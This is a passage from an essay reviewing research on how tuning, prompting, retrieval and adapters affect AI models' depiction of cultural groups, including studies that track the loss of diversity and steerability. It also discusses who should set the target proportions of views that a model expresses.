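One possible remedy is to train a model on what people in each group say. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang and colleagues tried this on six chat models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They used World Values Survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries, which gave about 24,000 training examples. They used supervised tuning, so the results are not direct evidence about preference tuning. The models then had to answer 31 questions as 80 other respondents per country would. Each prompt gave the person's country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status.

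Agreement with the real respondents rose in every model, by about 2 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. The differences between simulated people from different countries mostly disappeared.

| | Six models before tuning | Six models after tuning | Real respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between-group diversity | 17.5 to 31.2 | 3.9 to 10.0 | 37.9 |
| Share of answers matching the most common human answer | 39 to 42% | 48 to 58% | 50% |
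| Different options used per question | 2.06 to 2.66 | 1.06 to 1.65 | 3.61 |

Leaving American and Australian respondents out of the training data didn't help. Diversity then ranged from 0.5 to 10.6, so those two countries' answers were not the cause. Scores this low imply both merging and flattening, because if simulated people from different countries nearly always agree, people within any one country can't disagree much either.

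Agreement can rise while diversity falls because the agreement score, like one of the rewards Ziaei tried, is higher for uniform answers. A model that always answered yes for the River people would match the 60% of respondents who said yes, while one that reproduced their 60 to 40 split would match only 52% of respondents.

Zhang and colleagues call the shortcut majority anchoring. On a question about attending religious services, for example, the tuned models leaned heavily toward the answer that 39% of people gave. But the study's figures only partly fit that name. The tuned Qwen2.5 used an average of 1.06 options per question, so it gave almost everyone the same answer, but that answer matched the most common human answer only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for a model that always followed the majority.

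The tuned models seem to have settled on one answer per question, which was often the majority's but sometimes wrong. On trust in people of another nationality, for example, nearly all the models answered "not trust very much" for everyone, although 54% of real respondents trusted such people somewhat. The paper says the models chose a moderate option close to most people's answers. That doesn't explain the result, because an option chosen by more than half of people is always closer on average to respondents' answers than any other option.

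Like Ziaei's test, this one used greedy decoding. That may account for much of the apparent collapse, since Skobelev and colleagues found near-human variety after supervised tuning on the same survey. But greedy decoding can't explain an answer that contradicts the majority.

Zhang and colleagues suspect a deeper cause, the tendency of neural networks to learn solutions with a low rank. The rank of a model's internal representations is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. If tuning can use only a few directions, strong patterns shared by many countries could obscure finer differences. To look for evidence of this, the researchers recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for every question. In most comparisons, fewer than 10% of the neurons active before tuning were still active afterwards, and the set of newly active neurons was usually less than half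 the size of the original set.

This fits the hypothesis but supports it only weakly, because a model that gives everyone the same answer, for whatever reason, would probably use fewer neurons. The paper says that its analysis is not causal proof. A strict limit of this kind would also be hard to reconcile with the results from Skobelev and colleagues.

The paper's warning about minorities is based on the Nigerian cohort whose answers the models matched worst. Agreement with this cohort fell from 51.5 to 37.6 in Qwen2.5 but rose in three of the six models. Only the version tuned without Americans and Australians did worse in all six models, by 3 to 24%. Socioeconomic traits, not ethnicity, define the cohort, so the result can't show how tuning affects Nigeria's smaller ethnic groups.

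### Is a better prompt enough?

Prompting costs much less than training, but in that study even the untuned models gave less diverse answers than humans when the prompt included seven details about each person. The prompt may have reduced diversity further by telling the model to convince readers that the answer came from the person described, which encourages typical answers. The methods discussed earlier, such as asking for several answers, raising the temperature or mixing in another model, can make answers more varied, but they don't show the model which answers belong to which people.

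A prompt can also stop working after tuning. Dierking and colleagues tested this with everyday dilemmas that have two reasonable answers, such as one that puts the individual first and one that puts the group first. The dilemmas covered six cultural dimensions, and for each one the researchers tuned one copy of a model toward one side and another copy toward the opposite side. They used supervised tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

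With supervised tuning, the models came to choose the trained side by default on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability declined more slowly. Dierking and colleagues counted a question as steerable only if the model gave each side's answer when told to take that side. As training went on, the models increasingly gave the trained side's answer whatever the instruction said, including on questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of the training. With DPO and RLHF, a weaker KL penalty (a smaller λ) made the loss of steerability worse.

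A model might fail to follow such an instruction because it refuses, or because it no longer knows which answer the other side would give. To distinguish these causes, the researchers described one side's principle and asked the models only which of the two answers expressed it. The models' ability to recognize the right answer fell at nearly the same rate as their steerability, and they rarely followed an instruction when they failed this test. Refusal explained only a small share of the failures.

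The researchers trained the final Llama copies, whose recognition and steerability were both near zero, on recognition questions about both sides. After a small number of updates, both scores exceeded 90% on new questions, and the models mostly kept their trained default. Recognition training therefore restored access to a view without making the models express it more often unprompted.

Such a fast recovery suggests that most of the knowledge was still there. Free-form writing also suggests this, since some copies could still argue for the other side's answer when they no longer picked it from two options. That ability also declined with more training. The researchers note that the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the improvement may be transfer between two nearly identical tasks.

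The experiment was extreme by design, with every training example favouring the same side. When Dierking and colleagues repeated the supervised tuning on survey questions about religion, the default collapsed again but steerability declined only slightly. Ordinary preference tuning mixes many aims and may do less damage.

For a small people, the main limit on bringing back lost distinctions is what the model learned in its original training. Every large model has been trained on a great deal of text about individualism and collectivism. But if a model never learned how Hopi and Acoma pottery differ, further training would have to teach it the difference from scratch, and someone from those communities would have to supply the answers.

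### Setting how often each view should appear

Recognition training leaves the default alone. To change the default, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching. The developer writes down how often each view should appear, and training subtracts a second penalty, with its own weight δ, when the model's actual shares move away from that target. For a single prompt, the best solution is:

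new share(s) ∝ tuned share(s)^(λ/(λ + δ)) × target share(s)^(δ/(λ + δ))

Here, s is a view, and its tuned share is how often it would appear after ordinary preference tuning. A large δ brings the result close to the target. The method changes only how often each view appears. Among answers that express the same view, those with higher rewards keep their advantage, so the model can still learn to write well.

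Earlier, a panel of outsiders, 60% of whom preferred yes, pushed the River people from 60% yes to 99% and the Hill people from 30% to 96%. Suppose the developer sets the real figures as targets and keeps λ at 0.1:

| Weight of the new penalty (δ) | River people answering yes | Hill people answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary tuning) | 99% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 76% |
| 1 | 68% | 38% |
| Exact match to the target | 60% | 30% |

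When δ is 1, the gap between the peoples is back to 30 points and most of the disagreement within each people has returned. Under the formula, a view with a share in the target never disappears completely, however small λ becomes, but a large difference in reward can still make it rare.

The version that Dierking and colleagues ran offers less protection. Estimating shares for every prompt would take too many samples, so they pooled the answers to all prompts that raised the same issue. If a developer pooled the River and Hill prompts in equal numbers and set a target of 45% yes, the model could meet it by answering yes to 60% of the River prompts and 30% of the Hill prompts. It could also meet it with 45% for both, which would merge the two peoples, or with 90% and 0%. To rule out these other splits, the developer would need to set a separate target for each people.

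The evidence so far comes from two runs on one model with 8 billion parameters. One run rewarded indulgence over restraint while aiming for an even split on individualism. In both runs, the model moved toward the rewarded side of one dimension and closer to the target on the other. The language model GPT-5.6-Luna rated each answer on a seven-point scale. Its ratings may be adequate for individualism, but the automatic judges described earlier often missed cultural errors. The method can only change how often a model gives the kinds of answers it already produces.

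### Giving the model something to read

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can add knowledge without any training, by searching for relevant text and putting it into the prompt. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured how RAG affects the range of claims in a model's answers. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 prompt templates, and broke the answers into 70 million claims. They then grouped claims with the same meaning and calculated the effective number of different claims, using the same kind of formula as the Vendi score.

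On average, the models scored about 940 without retrieval and 70% higher with it. The top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110, while even the best model, GPT-5, averaged only 2,621. Newer versions generally made more varied claims than older ones, except in the Qwen family. Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. Since larger models tend to store more rare facts, this suggests that more of what they store is missing from their output.

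Retrieval helped most with topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China. Across the 12 countries and a set of general topics, the gain correlated strongly with how varied the search results were (0.73). The researchers had searched from the United States, which may have turned up less material about other places. If retrieval works best where sources are plentiful, it could widen the gap between large and small peoples while improving answers about both.

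For eight countries, Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims with the English and local-language Wikipedia pages on the same topics. The claims reflected the English pages significantly more for five countries and the local-language pages significantly more for none. This bias is not surprising, since all the prompts were in English. Retrieval from local-language sources is a promising remedy, but the researchers didn't test it.

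The study also covered only topics with a reasonably good English Wikipedia article, which excludes much of what matters to small peoples. A model can make a wide range of claims without distinguishing between groups. If software retrieved one general article on Pueblo peoples for both the Hopi and the Acoma, the answers about each might contain many more facts and still be interchangeable. If outsiders wrote the article, the model would repeat their view of both peoples.

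Image generators can also use retrieved text. *Culture-TRIP* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2025) looks up little-known objects on Wikipedia and the web, then has a language model add the visual details to the prompt and revise it against a set of cultural criteria. The paper's example is the *hangari*, a Korean vessel. An image model that has never learned the word may still be able to draw the vessel from a description of its shape, colour and material. This is also prompt rewriting, but it uses retrieved facts instead of a language model's guesses. It should work best for objects that can be described in a few sentences. A people's faces, or the way a family sits down to eat, are much harder to describe in a prompt.

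### Data from one community or place

Where no good source exists, researchers have to create one. Stepanyan and colleagues built a collection covering 29 countries and 20 languages from databases, a language model and people's own contributions. They used it to examine what models mention by default, asking questions such as which dishes to recommend to a friend who is a chef. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o mentioned items from the United States far more often than items from most other countries. The researchers suggest that developers could also train models on the collection, but they did not do so themselves, so whether it would correct the imbalance is unknown.

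It would help small peoples only indirectly. Landmarks and historical events make up about 90% of the data, and the contributions from local people cover only nine countries. The researchers assigned one main language to each country, which they admit doesn't fit places like India and Nigeria. They also checked only the least popular 30% of the language model's suggestions, so errors may remain among the popular ones, where widely shared clichés would most likely appear.

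Developers of image generators have gone further and trained on local material. *Seedream 2.0* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a generator built to understand Chinese culture. Its developers collected a small set of captioned pictures of Chinese food, plants, architecture and folk culture by hand, then used an image and text search engine to find similar ones. They wrote captions in Chinese and English, and adapted a bilingual language model to interpret prompts. These steps address several of the causes discussed earlier, including missing pictures, vague captions and poor handling of the language.

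*JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller generator, with under 0.4 billion parameters, that also learned from Chinese text. Its developers credit this training for convincing ink paintings and historical dress in pictures based on classical poems. If they are right, even a small generator can learn a visual tradition. But the evidence is a set of pictures the developers selected from their own results, and China has an enormous supply of captioned images. Drawing historical dress well also doesn't show that the model can draw the varied clothes people wear now.

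A more realistic option for a small community is an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the main model stays unchanged. Yang, Nah and colleagues (2026), in *From Remembering to Shaping*, trained one for the image model FLUX.1-dev on 312 pictures of Haipai architecture, the mixture of Chinese and Western styles associated with Shanghai. Verma and colleagues estimated that a model needs 200 to 600 pictures to learn a face or an art style, and even a people of a few thousand could gather about as many as the Haipai adapter used.

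Eighteen people who had lived, worked or studied in Shanghai for at least three years then worked in pairs to build a street in virtual reality from generated objects. One pair began with the standard model, and one of them said, "This doesn't look like Shanghai." When they switched to the adapter and asked for a red restaurant, it produced a two-storey building in a retro Shanghai style that met their expectations.

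This suggests that a few hundred pictures can bring back a local style, but the study was not a controlled comparison. Participants could choose whether to use the adapter and knew when they were using it, and the software added the words "Shanghai building" to the prompt whenever they did. Only two of the 18 participants gave Shanghai as their hometown. A fair test would show residents unlabelled pictures made with and without the adapter, along with pictures of a similar city.

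The example also shows how an adapter could replace merging with flattening, so that a place or group looks distinct from others but loses its own variety. The pair had asked for a red restaurant, not an old one. Shanghai has plenty of modern restaurants, but an adapter trained on a single historical style may make them all look retro. Similarly, an adapter trained on pictures from a single festival could make a model show every member of a small ethnic group in festival costume, even in everyday scenes.

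*Virtual Urbanism* (2026) describes a Tokyo pilot study that used a separate adapter for each of several areas. The same design would suit neighbouring peoples, since training on one people's pictures couldn't alter another's adapter. Someone would still have to choose the right adapter for each request, and a system that chose the same one for every "Native American" prompt would merge the peoples again.

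### Who should set the target?

Correcting a model's proportions requires a standard for what they should be. Suppose a country has 900,000 River people and 100,000 Hill people, and a user asks for stories about a family there without naming a people. One family in ten would be Hill if the stories followed population shares, and one in two if they followed equal shares. On the survey question, the country's default answer would be 57% yes with population shares and 45% with equal shares.

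Population shares are easier to defend as a description of the country, but a people that makes up one ten-thousandth of the population would appear in only one story in 10,000. Equal shares make small peoples appear more often, but each group's share depends on how the groups are defined. If the River people's nine clans each count as a group, the Hill people's share drops from a half to a tenth.

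When the user names a group, neither rule matters. A request for a story about a Hill family should produce one, and the correct answer to the survey question is 30% under any rule. The dispute over shares is therefore about omission and defaults, and a developer could fix merging without settling it.

Dierking and colleagues leave the choice of target to developers and say that how to choose it needs further study. They invented the two targets used in their own experiments. Both split the answers evenly between the two sides, with none at the neutral midpoint, which probably matches no real population.

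The third option is to let the community decide, which matters most when the user has named that community. A people might want its artists credited, its towns shown as they are today, or no pictures of its ceremonies at all. No rule about shares can express that last wish. But someone still has to speak for the community. Engelmann and Susser point out that consultation ranges from a token gesture to real influence. The company usually decides whom to invite, what they may discuss and whether their advice changes the model. Even when a panel of raters is varied, a standard reward model turns their disagreements into one score, which can amount to an average of their views.

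Members may also want different things. One pair in the Shanghai study disagreed about whether old alleyways or modern towers represented the authentic city, and settled on a high-rise with traditional Chinese details. Two people can reach that compromise in conversation, but a developer who imposed it on everyone would be blending distinct views into a composite.

The best target probably depends on the use. A simulated survey should reproduce the real distribution of answers, including views that its users hope to change. For a portrait of a named people, the judgement of its members should count for much more than a statistic. When a prompt names no group, no choice of shares is neutral, and developers should at least publish the shares they have chosen.

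### Recognition and the danger of fixed types

Engelmann and Susser think that asking which target is accurate is the wrong place to start. One of their examples is an older study of image search, in which "doctor" returned mostly men and "nurse" mostly women. Those results roughly matched the American workforce, but they may have helped to keep women in lower-status jobs. On this view, a less accurate set of pictures could be more just, although Engelmann and Susser accept that there are reasonable arguments for accuracy, such as people's need to trust what a system shows them.

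Their alternative, recognition, is the test of equal participation that they take from Fraser. Fraser says a society can fail this test by burdening people with excessive "difference" or by failing to acknowledge what is distinctive about them. Merging clearly fails to acknowledge what is distinctive about a people. The pictures that put Indigenous Americans in feathers whatever they were doing are closer to excessive difference. A developer who fixed merging by showing every Wampanoag person in correct and highly distinctive regalia would burden them with excessive difference instead.

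Fraser's view of recognition also limits what a community can demand. She would judge a claim by how it affects people's standing, both between groups and within the group. If a community's leaders wanted a model to show only men in positions of respect, the claim would fail because it would lower the standing of the community's women.

The weakness of this approach is that it gives developers no numerical target. Fraser says that no algorithm can calculate equal participation, and Engelmann and Susser want people to settle such questions through public argument. Meanwhile the model keeps producing pictures, and leaving it unchanged is also a choice about how it portrays people. In some uses, equal treatment requires accuracy. For example, diabetes advice for a Kikuyu patient needs to cover food that Kikuyu people eat, not Zimbabwean sadza. Engelmann and Susser accept that inaccuracy is a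 useful warning sign, and it seems to me a very good one for detecting merged groups. Recognition is more useful for checking a proposed repair.

Even a successful repair may misrepresent a group. Training a model toward a description requires someone to settle on that description, while real groups mix, argue and change. The version that enters the dataset may come from the group's most powerful members, and others may then feel pressure to live up to it. Stepanyan and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk, that their own collection could create new stereotypes by simplifying cultures. They also observe that food and clothing change quickly.

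Finer labels make a model less likely to merge groups, but can make it more likely to reduce each group to a fixed type. Replacing "Native American" with "Wampanoag", and then with "Mashpee Wampanoag", makes it harder to confuse one people with another. But each step leaves fewer pictures and fewer people to supply them, until the model may base its depiction of everyone in a town on a handful of photographs from one summer. Recording who contributed each picture and when, and including ordinary days as well as ceremonies, would reduce this risk.

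How easily a community can change its mind also matters. Developers can replace or delete an adapter without changing the main model, so a community could update its adapter every few years or withdraw it. Removing a description is much harder once the main model has been trained on it.
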